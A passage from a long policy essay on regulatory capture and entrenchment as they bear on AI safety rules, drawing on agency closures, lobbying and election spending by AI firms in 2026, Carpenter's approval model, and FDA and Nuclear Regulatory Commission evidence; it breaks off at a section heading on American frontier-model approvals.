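Politics can override this caution. Lewis found that political turnover is one of the main causes of closure and that the risk rises when an agency's opponents gain power. Supporters can also affect whether an agency survives. *Policy Networks and the US Congressional Efforts* (2012) compares four bodies that Congress tried to eliminate in the 1980s and 1990s. Congress abolished the ICC, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had controlled airline fares and routes, and the Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised it on science.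 The National Endowment for the Arts survived, and the article argues that an active network of supporters helped it resist.

So agencies do close, including two that scholars had long treated as textbook cases of capture. But this is only modest reassurance for anyone worried about entrenchment. Congress did not close the ICC until 1995, though Huntington had diagnosed its decline in 1952. Closing an agency also doesn't always end its rules, because another body may take them over. Even counting closures takes some judgement. The American AI testing centre has changed its name without shutting, so a researcher who treated a new name as a closure would count it by mistake.

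### The life cycle against a standard of proof

*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) sets three requirements for showing that an industry has captured an agency. A scholar must offer a definition of the public interest that others could show to be wrong, show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry, and show that the industry acted deliberately and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move. Neither an agency's survival nor its friendliness with an industry proves capture.

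The ICC, the main example of the life cycle, meets this standard only in part. Huntington offered a theory of how agencies keep political support, but did not establish what rail policy would have served the public best. He did document a shift towards the railroads after 1918, but Congress ordered some of it in a 1920 law requiring the ICC to set rates high enough to give the industry a fair return. On industry action, Huntington collected pages of railroad praise for the commission. The praise shows that the railroads were content with the policy, but they may have done little to bring it about.

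Writers on capture have often filled this gap with a letter that Richard Olney, a railroad lawyer who soon became attorney general, sent to a railroad president in 1892. Anticipating Bernstein, Olney predicted that the ICC would lean further towards the railroads' view as it grew older, and advised his correspondent "not to destroy the Commission, but to utilize it". Carpenter and Moss point out, however, that the letter is a forecast by one man with a stake in the matter and cannot show that the forecast came true. They think the Civil Aeronautics Board comes closest to a proven American case, but even there they find the evidence of industry action and intent elusive.

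The economist W. Kip Viscusi observed that large textile companies stopped asking for changes to the federal limit on cotton dust once they had complied with it. He presumed that they now valued the cost of compliance as a barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss reply that the rule could equally have lasted because of inertia, the many obstacles to changing any American law, or public support. In Carpenter's model of product approval, established firms end up protected even when they have not captured the regulator. The licensed developers in the chemical-weapons example would be in much the same position as the textile companies, and their silence about the old test would not show that they valued it as a barrier to newcomers.

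Carpenter and Moss accept that their standard, which requires proof of intent, will miss some real cases, because companies rarely write down an intention to mislead a regulator. The standard also fits entrenchment imperfectly, since entrenchment can occur without an industry culprit or bad intent.

Carpenter and Moss also describe "corrosive" capture, in which companies get rules weakened or left unenforced, and they think most recent complaints about capture concern this kind. Bernstein's old commission guards the existing order, but an agency under corrosive capture may change its rules readily, always to require less of companies. In the conclusion to the same book, Moss and Carpenter judge that compelling evidence no longer supports the older and more extreme diagnoses. Bernstein's four stages describe the ICC's first sixty-five years fairly well, but a general claim about agencies would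 require evidence from many agencies of different ages and some way to separate the effect of age from other changes around them.

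## Who gains and who loses from AI safety rules

Like the ICC, the AI oversight bodies of 2026 face groups that want different things from them. There are at least six such groups, and few have had to defend a rule yet, so the table's account of what each would fight for is partly an inference from what it stands to gain.

| Group | What it would defend | What it would resist | How it exerts influence |
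|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier laboratories | Rules that match what they already do | Delayed releases, differing state laws | Lobbyists, election spending, technical advice |
| Smaller and open-weight developers | Exemptions for small or open models | Fixed compliance costs, limits on releasing weights | Investors, trade groups, national governments |
| Safety nonprofits and their funders | Testing and reporting duties | Repeal, federal override of state laws | Research, advocacy, allied political committees |
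| Evaluation and audit organisations | Compulsory outside testing by their own methods | Rival methods, free public testing | Contracts and joint research with government |
| Officials | Their budgets, powers and past decisions | Abolition, blame for an accident | Drafting and advice inside government |
| Professions that AI threatens | Limits on AI in their own field | Cheap AI substitutes | Unions and professional associations |

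### What the laboratories spend

The older technology companies have lobbied Washington heavily for years, and the AI laboratories are catching up. Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of a Financial Times report, gives figures for the first half of 2026. Google spent about $6.5 million on federal lobbying and Microsoft about $5 million, much as in earlier years. OpenAI nearly doubled its spending to $2.22 million, and Anthropic nearly tripled its spending to $3.53 million. By the second quarter Anthropic was outspending the chip maker Nvidia, according to Stan (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*. Meta led the big technology companies in the third quarter with $5.9 million, according to Gold (2026) in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*. American lobbying reports do not break down spending by issue,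 so these totals also cover data centres, antitrust and many other issues.

Election spending is far larger. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million that AI companies, their executives and their investors gave to political groups before the 2026 midterm elections. Much of it went to super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. The rest went to nonprofits that can keep their donors secret.

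Donors are funding two opposing political networks. Leading the Future, which started in August 2025 with about $100 million, wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) lists among its largest donors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna. The other network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Its nonprofit arm received $20 million from Anthropic early in 2026, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave the network $1 million. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, notes that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the company's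 money on elections, though a gift for other purposes can still free up other funds for campaigning.

The two networks' super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Sledge's analysis of federal records found that $50.7 million of their money went into primaries, including $21.3 million into the one in which Alex Bores ran for Congress. Bores, a New York state legislator, co-wrote the state's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against him, and Public First spent even more in his favour. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

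Neither network has gained much from its spending. Leading the Future's candidates won 25 of their first 26 primaries, according to a news story reprinted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, but a committee can get a record like that by backing favourites. By late October, only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The largest such expense was the $4.8 million that Leading the Future's affiliates spent supporting a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that most of the money that AI and cryptocurrency committees together spent on competitive races supported losing candidates.

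However, the main purpose may be to frighten legislators rather than to win seats. The cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, Fairshake, built up a large fund in 2024 and used it to punish candidates who favoured rules the industry disliked. If such spending frightens other legislators, some bills will never be introduced, and counts of wins and losses won't reflect that effect. But legislators may fear voters more. On the night of the midterms, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures.

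### Groups with less money

Smaller developers have no comparable committee. Investors often speak for them, and Andreessen Horowitz has long argued that safety rules would hurt start-ups. But a fund that owns shares in both large and small developers may accept a rule that favours the large ones. In Europe, a national government can argue for a local company. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for a provision in the EU AI Act that would exempt the company from some duties.

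If safety nonprofits are right about the dangers, safer AI benefits everyone, and Olson's reasoning predicts that hardly anyone will pay for it voluntarily. A single large donor can solve that problem by paying for everyone else, as Anthropic has partly done for Public First, but the nonprofits then depend on a company whose products the rules cover. Public First (2026) reported to the Federal Election Commission that its main super PAC took in $3.41 million between April and June, so losing one $20 million gift would matter a great deal to the network. The dependence also makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether a position comes from the campaigners or the donor.

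Evaluation companies and laboratories that sell tests have a clearer commercial interest, but there is little record of their money. Their access to government is easier to see. AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* criticizes the role that companies such as Scale AI played in setting testing standards at the British and American safety institutes. The institutes needed that expertise, and a company that helps write a testing method learns how to sell it. If governments later make the method compulsory, the company will have a reason to oppose replacing it.

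Officials have small budgets and no lobbyists, but they influence the wording of rules and have their own careers to consider. One expert whom researchers interviewed in 2024 predicted that companies would compete to hire whoever wrote the first AI rules, because those people would have so many connections. Companies also pay for some technical posts inside government that public budgets do not cover. These posts give legislators' offices people who understand the technology, but those people may sincerely find strict rules unworkable, which would benefit the companies.

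### What studies of industry influence have found

The most careful early study of capture in American AI policy is *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* by Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024). In January and February 2024, they held 17 interviews with experts from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States. None of the experts worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The researchers showed each expert a table of ways industry can influence policy, asked which mattered most, and sorted the answers into categories.

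Experts in 15 of the 17 interviews named agenda-setting as a way companies influence policy, meaning that they shape which problems and solutions officials consider. For example, a company might run a workshop for congressional staff on the risks it thinks are important, or publish its own safety policy before anyone has written a law. Direct advocacy came up in 13 interviews and industry influence over academic research in 10. Only four experts called donations and gifts an important channel, but the interviews took place more than a year before the super PAC Leading the Future existed.

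Most of the experts feared that industry would get weak rules or none. Stigler's theory points to a different danger, barriers to entry, but only three experts discussed the use of AI policy to affect competition, and two of those doubted that this concern applied. One thought that developers had no reason to build barriers around products they had not yet managed to sell, an argument that has become less convincing over time. The other pointed out that a billion-dollar training run already keeps most newcomers out. Most of the experts did not think that industry had captured American AI policy.

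Seventeen interviews can show what informed people worry about, but not how much influence companies have. The researchers found some experts through personal referral, and gave interviewees a list of mechanisms that may have steered their answers. The study is now mainly useful as a historical record of what experts expected before there was much regulation to capture.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, read news articles and labelled them using a fixed list of 27 mechanisms. The mechanisms fall into five categories and range from lobbying and bribery to hyping a technology or "playing victim". One set of 25 articles was drawn at random from 100 that the researchers and their colleagues had collected because they seemed relevant. The other set was 75 Reuters articles published between October 2023 and March 2025, around the time of three international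 AI summits and the final negotiations over the EU AI Act.

The 100 articles contained 249 instances of the mechanisms. Companies often disregarded existing law or interpreted it in disputed ways, and attempts to influence public debate were also common. Nearly half of the articles also included an argument justifying industry's position, most often that regulation stifles innovation.

These numbers depend heavily on how the researchers chose and read the articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the hand-collected articles but only 3% of the Reuters ones. Two people read each article separately, and at first they chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35. They then discussed their disagreements and agreed on final labels. This corrected some plain mistakes, but another pair of readers might have chosen different labels.

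Coding news articles can show which tactics reporters describe and which arguments tend to appear alongside them, and it gives later researchers a checklist. It cannot show how common a tactic is, because reporters never hear about some private meetings, or whether the tactic worked. This list counts lobbying as a mechanism of capture whether or not the lobbyist succeeds, and whether or not his goal is good for the public. The counts therefore cannot meet Carpenter and Moss's standard of proof for capture. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure the extent of capture or test its causes, yet they urge policymakers to treat it as an emergency. That conclusion may be right, but it needs evidence from outside their data, including some comparison with other industries.

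Neither study explains why AI should be more prone to capture than, say, farming. Metcalf (2025) argues that it is in *AI safety and regulatory capture*. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a legal paper that draws on Metcalf, lists three conditions that make AI vulnerable: rapid innovation, companies that know much more than their regulators, and resources concentrated in a few hands. For example, an official who has to update a safety test every six months will need help from people who have seen the newest models. Nearly all of those people work for a handful of companies, which can afford to send someone to every meeting.

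Metcalf defines capture broadly, as powerful organisations using regulation to enrich themselves unjustly. The definition includes organisations outside the regulated industry, so it covers some cases that other writers would leave out. His three conditions explain influence better than they explain entrenchment. Rapid innovation gives companies more chances to shape a rule, but it also forces officials to reopen the rule more often.

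### Bootleggers and Baptists

Some critics think the real danger is an alliance between companies and sincere campaigners. The economist Bruce Yandle described this pattern in the 1980s with an example from the American South, where some places banned Sunday alcohol sales. Baptists supported the ban because they thought drinking on the Sabbath was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, benefited because the ban closed their legal competitors that day.

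The Baptists and the bootleggers never had to meet. Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the ban, which bootleggers could not. Bootleggers had money to offer, and a politician could take it while speaking only about morality. A Baptist might have been just as happy with a campaign to discourage drinking, but only a ban on legal sales would help a bootlegger. According to the theory, then, when several rules would serve the moral aim, the one that survives will tend to be one that somebody also profits from.

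The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has applied this account to AI, with safety advocates as the Baptists and AI companies as the bootleggers. The advocates ask for rules to prevent catastrophe, and large developers support versions that smaller ones cannot afford. An expert in Wei and colleagues' study described a milder form of this motive. A large company may want the law to require what it already does, because it would spend nothing extra while its competitors had to catch up.

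Anthropic is the obvious candidate for the bootlegger's role because it sells frontier models and funds a campaign for stricter rules on them. But a company that sincerely feared its own technology would do the same, so the donation alone doesn't reveal Anthropic's motive. Better evidence would come from a case in which safety and profit conflict, but none has arisen yet. Such a case would arise if an old rule stopped detecting danger but still held back Anthropic's competitors. A bootlegger would then defend the rule, while a sincere campaigner would want to replace it.

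Much of the industry's behaviour also fits the theory badly, because laboratories have repeatedly fought safety rules. *Reverse Regulatory Capture*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says OpenAI lobbied to keep its GPT models out of the EU AI Act's "high risk" class, which carries strict duties. Experts told Wei and colleagues that the industry had tried to raise the Act's compute thresholds so that fewer models would count as advanced, and that trade associations generally lobbied against any rules on general-purpose AI. Leading the Future spent millions to defeat a candidate best known for a safety law. The network calls its goal a "national regulatory framework", which NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, describes as an industry euphemism for stopping states from enforcing AI laws.

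A defender of the theory could answer that bootleggers oppose every rule until one becomes unavoidable, and then try to shape it. They may well do this, but the answer makes the theory harder to test, because support for a safety bill and opposition to it would both count as evidence of the same motive.

Accusations of regulatory capture can also serve commercial interests. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some companies and investors who make them, including Andreessen Horowitz. An investor who wants no regulation has good reason to claim that every proposed rule favors some other company.

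### Doctors, lawyers and teachers

Dean Ball, an American policy writer, worries less about AI companies than about the people whose work AI might replace. He made this argument in Hyperdimensional's *The Political Economy of AI Regulation* in 2024, while California was debating SB 1047, an earlier bill on frontier models. It would have created a state body, the Frontier Model Division, to receive safety certificates from developers. Ball's biography now lists him as Head of Strategic Futures at OpenAI, according to Buteau's *Lessons from Dean W. Ball*, so he has an interest in how governments treat AI labs.

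Ball assumes that over ten or twenty years AI will threaten the income of politically powerful groups such as doctors, lawyers and teachers, and that those groups will press regulators, either directly or through elected politicians.

He then imagines an official at a new agency whose job is to prevent catastrophes. If models cause catastrophes, the FBI and other agencies will take over much of the work. If they don't, the official has little to do and a budget to justify. Meanwhile, parents begin to teach their children at home with AI tutoring services, public schools lose pupils, and teachers' unions ask their allies in the legislature to act. The agency has no authority over education, but it oversees the general-purpose models that these services run on and has experts who understand them.

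So the official rereads the developer's safety certificate and finds its promise of "reasonable" safety doubtful. The agency demands internal records, and perhaps sues. The following year, grateful legislators give it more staff and wider powers. Ball noted that SB 1047 would also have let the Division lower the compute threshold for fine-tuned models (existing models trained further for a particular use). He saw no reason the Division could not have set that threshold low enough to cover nearly any model for schools or law firms.

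Nobody in this story begins with a bad motive. The agency drifts from its original task because that task is vague, its powers are broad, and a well-organised group has an urgent complaint. Ball argues that the risk comes from rules on models, because a general-purpose model is used for nearly everything. A rule about what people do with AI would be less useful to the teachers' union.

Unions and medical associations solved the free-rider problem long ago, while a new lobby still has to. They also have members in every legislative district. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds finance, media and many other white-collar services to the list of threatened groups, so pressure could come from several groups at once.

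No AI safety body has yet behaved like this, though, and the threatened professions have more direct methods. A state medical board already decides who may practise medicine, so doctors who want to stop an AI system from giving diagnoses can go to the board or to the legislature. They would need the frontier-model agency only if those routes failed. The clearest sign that Ball was right would be if an agency with a mandate on catastrophic risk investigated tutoring or legal advice after a professional body asked it to.

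A reader who shared Ball's concerns raised a different objection in a comment on the essay. The reader argued that if a scandal broke when no AI agency existed, legislators would write a new law in a panic, under pressure from the same interest groups, and that it might be broader than anything a small existing agency would have done. On this view, a narrow rule now helps protect against a worse one later. Ball seems to have moved some way in this direction. He opposed SB 1047 but supports SB 53, the law that California eventually passed, according to a summary of an interview, *Dean Ball on how AI is a huge deal*. He still thinks that early rules restrict later choices and that governments should wait for a problem to take shape before they regulate it.

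### Which groups are distributional coalitions

Doctors' and lawyers' associations come closest to Olson's definition of a coalition as an organised group that seeks a larger share of income rather than a larger total. Teachers' unions fit to the extent that they protect jobs at pupils' expense, which is disputed. None of these groups yet depends on an AI safety rule for its income, but all are established coalitions that could start using such rules to seek a larger share.

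Leading the Future is organised and rich, but whether it seeks a larger share of national income for developers or a larger total depends on the value of the laws it opposes. Suppose that differing state laws cost developers $500 million a year and prevent no accidents. A national rule that removed them would make the country richer, and developers would receive much of the gain. Now suppose the same laws prevent accidents that would cost other people $2 billion a year. Removing the laws would still save developers $500 million, but everyone else would lose four times as much. The network fits Olson's definition only in the second case, and nobody has reliable figures for the accidents. In either case, it mostly wants to stop new rules and remove existing ones, so if it entrenched any rules, they would be weak ones.

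The frontier laboratories are not a single coalition, since they fund opposite sides. They could become one if they agreed on a rule that suited them all, such as a national standard based on their current practices. Public First is organised, but its stated aim would benefit the whole public, and the evidence so far does not show that its main funder wants the rules in order to gain market share. Smaller developers are too scattered to count as a coalition, and officials are not organised as a group outside their agencies.

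Under Olson's theory, evaluation companies have the motive to form a coalition and are few enough to do it, but no US federal rule yet forces developers to buy their tests, so they earn fees but no economic rent. A law requiring outside testing from a short list of approved evaluators would create the coalition almost at once, because each company on the list would have a large share of the business to protect.

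## Why approval systems favour established firms

Large developers can gain from an approval system without lobbying for it. Carpenter (2004), in *Protection without Capture*, showed mathematically that older and larger companies would tend to get faster approvals even if all companies had equal political influence and equally good products. He had in mind the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell a new drug, but much of the reasoning applies to any official who has to decide whether to approve a product without being certain that it is safe.

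### A regulator that learns by waiting

In Carpenter's model, the regulator cares about its reputation for keeping people safe. If it approves a dangerous drug, a later recall won't restore that reputation, because the mistake will already be public. But patients and companies press for a decision, so the regulator has to choose when to stop testing.

While tests continue, the harm that the regulator observes follows

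X(t) = μt + σz(t)

Here X(t) is the total harm seen by time t, and μ is the product's true danger, the rate at which it hurts people. The last term is luck, which averages zero, and σ sets its typical size. A drug with a μ of 2 a month would cause an average of 20 injuries in a ten-month trial, but one trial might record 14 and another 27. The regulator sees only the injuries and has to estimate μ from them. It starts from what it knows about similar products and revises the estimate as results arrive. Each month of testing reduces its uncertainty, though by less than the month before.

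Suppose approving a drug is worth 100 to the regulator, mostly in relief from pressure, and it discounts the future at 10% a year, so approval is equivalent to receiving 10 every year for ever. If it knew the danger exactly, it would approve any drug that would damage its reputation by less than 10 a year. But an estimate of 9 is not low enough while the true figure might be 14, because approval cannot be undone and another month of testing could reveal the mistake. The regulator therefore waits until its estimate is below 10 by some margin, which shrinks as its uncertainty falls. Some products never reach that point, so the regulator can keep them off the market without formally rejecting them.

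### Familiar companies and early arrivals

A regulator learns how careful each company is by reviewing its products, so it has less uncertainty to resolve when a company with a long record submits a new product.

Suppose two AI developers submit equally safe models to a regulator that has reviewed many models from one developer and none from the other. The regulator needs 12 units of evidence before it will approve a model with good results, and each week of testing adds one unit. (Evidence is measured as the reciprocal of the variance of the regulator's estimate. Carpenter's regulator would adjust the 12 as results came in, but it is fixed here for simplicity.) The familiar developer's record is worth 6 units, so its model needs six weeks of testing. For the newcomer, the regulator knows only how the industry's models usually behave, which is worth 2 units, so its model needs ten weeks.

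If each week of delay costs $5 million, a six-week delay costs the familiar developer $30 million and a ten-week delay costs the newcomer $50 million. The newcomer is probably also less able to afford the loss. No official has favoured either developer, and a newcomer that survives will build up its own record.

Familiarity can even outweigh a slightly bad reputation. If the familiar developer's earlier models had been a little more dangerous than average, the regulator might want eight weeks instead of six, and that developer would still be approved first. Carpenter proves this only for fairly quick approvals. In a long review, the advantage of being known fades faster than the disadvantage of a bad reputation.

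A company can also gain by reaching a particular market early. In the model, pressure to approve a drug comes mainly from patients who have no treatment. If a disease has 100,000 sufferers and the first drug works for 60% of them, 60,000 people have reason to press for its approval. Once they have it, 40,000 people still lack a treatment that works. A second drug that works for 80% of sufferers would help only 32,000 of those, so the regulator faces about half as much pressure to approve it and takes longer, even though it is the better drug. A better drug can overcome this disadvantage only if the first one left enough patients without a treatment. In this example, even a perfect second drug would help only 40,000 people. If the first drug had worked for just 10% of sufferers, a second that worked for 90% would help 81,000 people, compared with the first drug's 10,000, and the regulator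 would have reason to approve it faster than the first.

This argument assumes that patients with a tolerable drug stop lobbying for a better or cheaper one. Carpenter points to AIDS campaigners, who protested in large numbers at the FDA's headquarters while the agency was reviewing a new drug, but went to the New York Stock Exchange to protest the price of an existing one. Large companies benefit because they can usually afford to enter new markets sooner. The advantage should be smaller where new products arrive quickly, since a regulator that expects something better next year gains less by approving today's product. This may limit the advantage in AI.

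### Evidence from American drug approvals

*Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?* (Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues, 2004) tested these ideas on 766 new drugs submitted to the FDA between 1979 and 2000. Fifteen months after submission, the FDA had approved more than 40% of the drugs from the largest companies, compared with 15% of those from small ones.

Much of that gap reflected how often the FDA had dealt with each company. Companies with six more past submissions waited about three months less. Companies' records with the FDA, including those combined through mergers, accounted for 30% to 55% of larger companies' advantage. Including patient organisations and press coverage of the disease raised the share explained to as much as 70%.

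Other results are hard to explain by regulatory capture. Foreign companies, which cannot legally contribute to American election campaigns, got approvals about two months sooner than domestic ones. Older companies waited longer, by about three months for every fifty years of age. The apparent effect of lobbying spending mostly disappeared once the researchers accounted for past submissions.

The lobbying test is weak, though. Records began only in 1997, so the researchers used two years of spending to represent two decades of influence. Companies may also have influenced the rules for clinical trials, which the study would have missed because it began only when a company applied for approval. After 1992, when companies began paying fees for reviews, larger companies still had an advantage that their past submissions could not explain.

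The evidence on early entry is more mixed. In the same data, the tenth drug for a disease waited about two months longer than the first, but this difference disappeared when the researchers compared drugs within broad disease categories. *Early Entrant Protection in Approval Regulation* (Carpenter, Zucker and colleagues, 2010) later found a clearer pattern among 1,080 drugs submitted between 1950 and 2006. A rise of one standard deviation in the logarithm of a drug's place in the queue went with 3.6 more months of waiting. The effect varied by disease but hardly by company, which points to pressure from patients. This larger sample contained only drugs that the FDA eventually approved, which may matter because leaving out unapproved drugs in the 2004 study more than halved the apparent advantage of size.

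### Why pioneers wait longer for medical devices

Medical devices show the opposite pattern. Stern (2017), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, found that the first company with a new type of high-risk device spent 7.2 months (34%) longer in review than the next company to enter the same category. Stern's conference summary describes this comparison, which uses approvals from 1977 to 2007. The figures imply that the first company waited about 28 months and the second about 21. Stern put the cost of the delay at 7% or more of the total cost of bringing such a device to market.

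Stern found that the novelty of a technology had little to do with approval times. FDAnews' *Regulatory Uncertainty Slows Approvals of Novel Devices*, a report on an earlier draft of Stern's paper, gives the example of implantable defibrillators, which correct dangerous heart rhythms. The FDA first approved one in 1983. From 1998 it put some modified versions in new product categories, and these took longer to approve even though its reviewers had years of experience with defibrillators. Published guidance on the evidence the FDA wanted did shorten reviews. After it appeared, approval times fell by about 6.6 months for drug-releasing stents, the tubes that hold arteries open, and by 2.8 months for heart valves.

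Drugs and devices probably differ because drug testing is more settled. After decades of regulation, drug companies know what a trial should look like, so pioneers and followers face much the same test, and patients' demands can decide which companies win approval faster. Devices are far more varied, so the first company with a new type has to help the FDA work out what to measure, and its followers can then use the same measures. Carpenter's model leaves this problem out because its regulator always knows how to run the test.

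Established firms may benefit in both cases. Small companies made up 7% to 17% of device pioneers, compared with 36% to 55% of drug pioneers, as one would expect if going first with a device were too expensive for them. An AI regulator could easily produce both effects. It might quickly approve the next version of a familiar chatbot but delay a model with a new kind of ability until officials devised a test for it.

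Approval rules can keep small companies out of older markets too. Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, studied device types that the FDA moved from its strictest class to a middle one. Patent filings and applications rose by 140% to 315% compared with similar devices, and small companies with little regulatory experience increased their activity most. The counts are small, however. Fiedler, in *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”*, puts the increase in new devices at 2.3 a year, from a base of 0.5. Serious injuries did not rise significantly, but Fiedler describes the safety results as somewhat noisy.

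The FDA took nearly a decade to move soft contact lenses, one of these device types, to the lower class. Rogers attributes the delay largely to the agency's reliance on data that belonged to manufacturers. This is closer to entrenchment than anything in the drug studies because companies already in the market held the evidence needed to change the rule, though Rogers does not show that they withheld it to keep rivals out.

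A system that protects incumbents may still be worth having. Grennan and Town (2015), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, compared medical device rules in the United States and Europe. They weighed what patients learn from tests against the cost and delay, and estimated that American testing was about as strict as it should be and that Europe would benefit from more testing.

### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission

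The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has licensed American reactors since 1975, and critics have long accused it of keeping new designs out. The process has been slow and expensive. Southern Company applied in 2008 to build two large reactors at its Vogtle site in Georgia and got its licence in 2012. NuScale, a much smaller company, submitted a small reactor design at the end of 2016, and the NRC certified it in 2023. NuScale said it spent more than $500 million developing the information for its application. Construction has been an obstacle too, and the Vogtle reactors took more than a decade to build after Southern got its licence.

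Both designs use ordinary water as a coolant, like existing American plants. Developers of other designs had a harder problem because the NRC had written its rules for large water-cooled reactors, and those rules did not suit many newer reactors, as Marshall and Camacho (2026) explain in *NRC approves new regulatory pathway for next-generation reactors*.

Carpenter's model fits this history fairly well. The NRC would take the blame for an accident but get little credit for a reactor that ran safely, and for decades customers could get their electricity from coal or gas instead. Approving an unfamiliar design therefore brought the agency a lot of uncertainty and little reward. The pressure on the agency has since changed. In June 2026 the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, argued that soaring demand for power required regulators to license reactors faster (Acharya, 2026, *‘Independence does not mean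 isolation’*).

In 2019 Congress told the NRC to write rules that would work for any type of reactor. The agency issued them as Part 53 in March 2026, more than a year before the legal deadline (Nuclear News, *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule*, 2026). They were the first new reactor approval rules since 1989, and the NRC calls them the first major update of its licensing standards since 1956 (ExchangeMonitor, *NRC ready to roll out new fast-track licensing for emerging nuclear technology*, 2026). Regulators expect them to cut design reviews to 18 months or less and application costs by at least half (Construction Owners, *NRC Finalizes Part 53 Rule, Opening Door for Faster, Cheaper Nuclear Construction*).

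Those dates support critics who call the NRC rigid, but entrenchment also involves a group that blocks reform, and that is harder to identify here. American utilities ordered hardly any reactors between the late 1970s and 2008, so for much of that time few companies needed new rules. The owners of existing plants are obvious candidates because strict licensing keeps out competitors, but they also pay to comply with the NRC's rules and stand to gain if it relaxes them. The overhaul the agency proposed in 2026 would apply to existing plants as well as new ones (Hale, 2026, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*).

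NRC (2026) also offered Part 53 as an additional route, so anyone who had mastered the older rules could keep using them. Adding a route is one way for a regulator to avoid a fight with people who have invested in the old one.

Other reforms have been more disruptive. The ADVANCE Act of July 2024 reduced fees for developers of advanced reactors and required the NRC to state in its mission that it should not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear power. President Trump went further in May 2025 with Executive Order 14300, which set an 18-month limit for decisions on new reactors and ordered a general rewrite of the rules. One of the resulting proposals is 553 pages long (Patel 2026, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*).

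A rule that the NRC finalised in October 2026 lets companies support a commercial application with test data from government reactor demonstration programmes (Hale, 2026, *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d*). This is reasonable, because the data are real evidence. But it helps companies that have already worked with the Energy or War Department, much as a long record helped the familiar developer in the AI example.

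Defenders of the older protections say the reforms are removing independence the NRC needs. In September 2026 the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released a letter to Nieh whose signatories wrote that the rewrite covered 47 regulations, 27 rulemakings and 71 guidance documents. They supported more efficient regulation but doubted that the NRC had properly assessed the combined effect on safety and independent oversight. They were particularly concerned about a plan to drop the requirement that companies keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable" and rely on fixed thresholds instead.

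A second dispute concerns the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts that Congress created to advise on reactor hazards. *Dems sound alarm over bill limiting independent reviews of nuclear reactors* (Patteson, 2026) reports that Democrats objected in July to a bill that would limit the committee's reviews. In November the NRC narrowed them anyway, limiting them to new technologies and other matters important to safety. The committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, welcomed the change, according to *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (Newsroom America, 2026). None of these objectors has an obvious financial stake in the old rules, unlike the laboratories in the chemical-weapons example.

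Each side may be right about some of the rules. Requirements for water-cooled reactors can be a poor fit for molten-salt reactors, and regulators can replace them without weakening outside review. Independent experts are also among those best placed to tell a regulator that a rule is out of date. Serious reactor accidents are so rare that it may take decades to gather enough safety data to settle the argument.

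### Telling capture from learning in AI approvals

If large AI developers get faster approvals, the reason could be political influence or that officials are already familiar with their work. Carpenter suggested several ways to tell these explanations apart in drug regulation, and the studies of drugs and devices suggest others. The two explanations predict different results when these tests are adapted to AI.

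| What to observe | If the regulator is learning | If developers have captured it |
|---|---|---|
| Developers with equally long records | Size makes little difference | The better-connected developer is faster |
| A developer's model causes serious harm | Its next review takes longer | Its next review changes little |
| A developer spends more on lobbying | Review times stay the same | Its reviews get faster |
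| Experienced reviewers leave | Familiar developers lose part of their lead | The lead lasts as long as the political support |
| The agency publishes its criteria | Newcomers catch up | Newcomers stay behind |

Real cases would be less clear-cut than these predictions. Carpenter shows that influence and early entry can reinforce each other, so evidence of learning would not rule out capture. He also suspects that famous companies lose less than others when reviewers leave, because the new staff will already have heard of them.

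Outsiders would need the dates of every submission and decision, including for models the agency never cleared. They cannot get these dates for the American review of frontier models because it is secret. Even with full records, a handful of developers releasing a few models a year would take decades to produce as many cases as the drug studies had. Researchers will probably have to rely on individual episodes, such as how the leading developers react when an agency offers to publish its criteria.

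A regulator that is only learning can still create a group with a reason to resist change. The familiar developer in the example earned its four-week lead through a long record on the existing test. If a better test made that record irrelevant, the developer's next model would need ten weeks like everyone else's. With $20 million at stake, the developer would have a reason to object to the new test.

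## The American approval system for frontier AI models

American law does not require developers to get permission before releasing a frontier model. The leading developers have had good reason to seek permission anyway since June 2026, when the government took two models off the market. Officials have never published the terms of their reviews, but the system's short history shows which groups shaped it and what they might later want to keep.

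### How a voluntary review came to work like a licence

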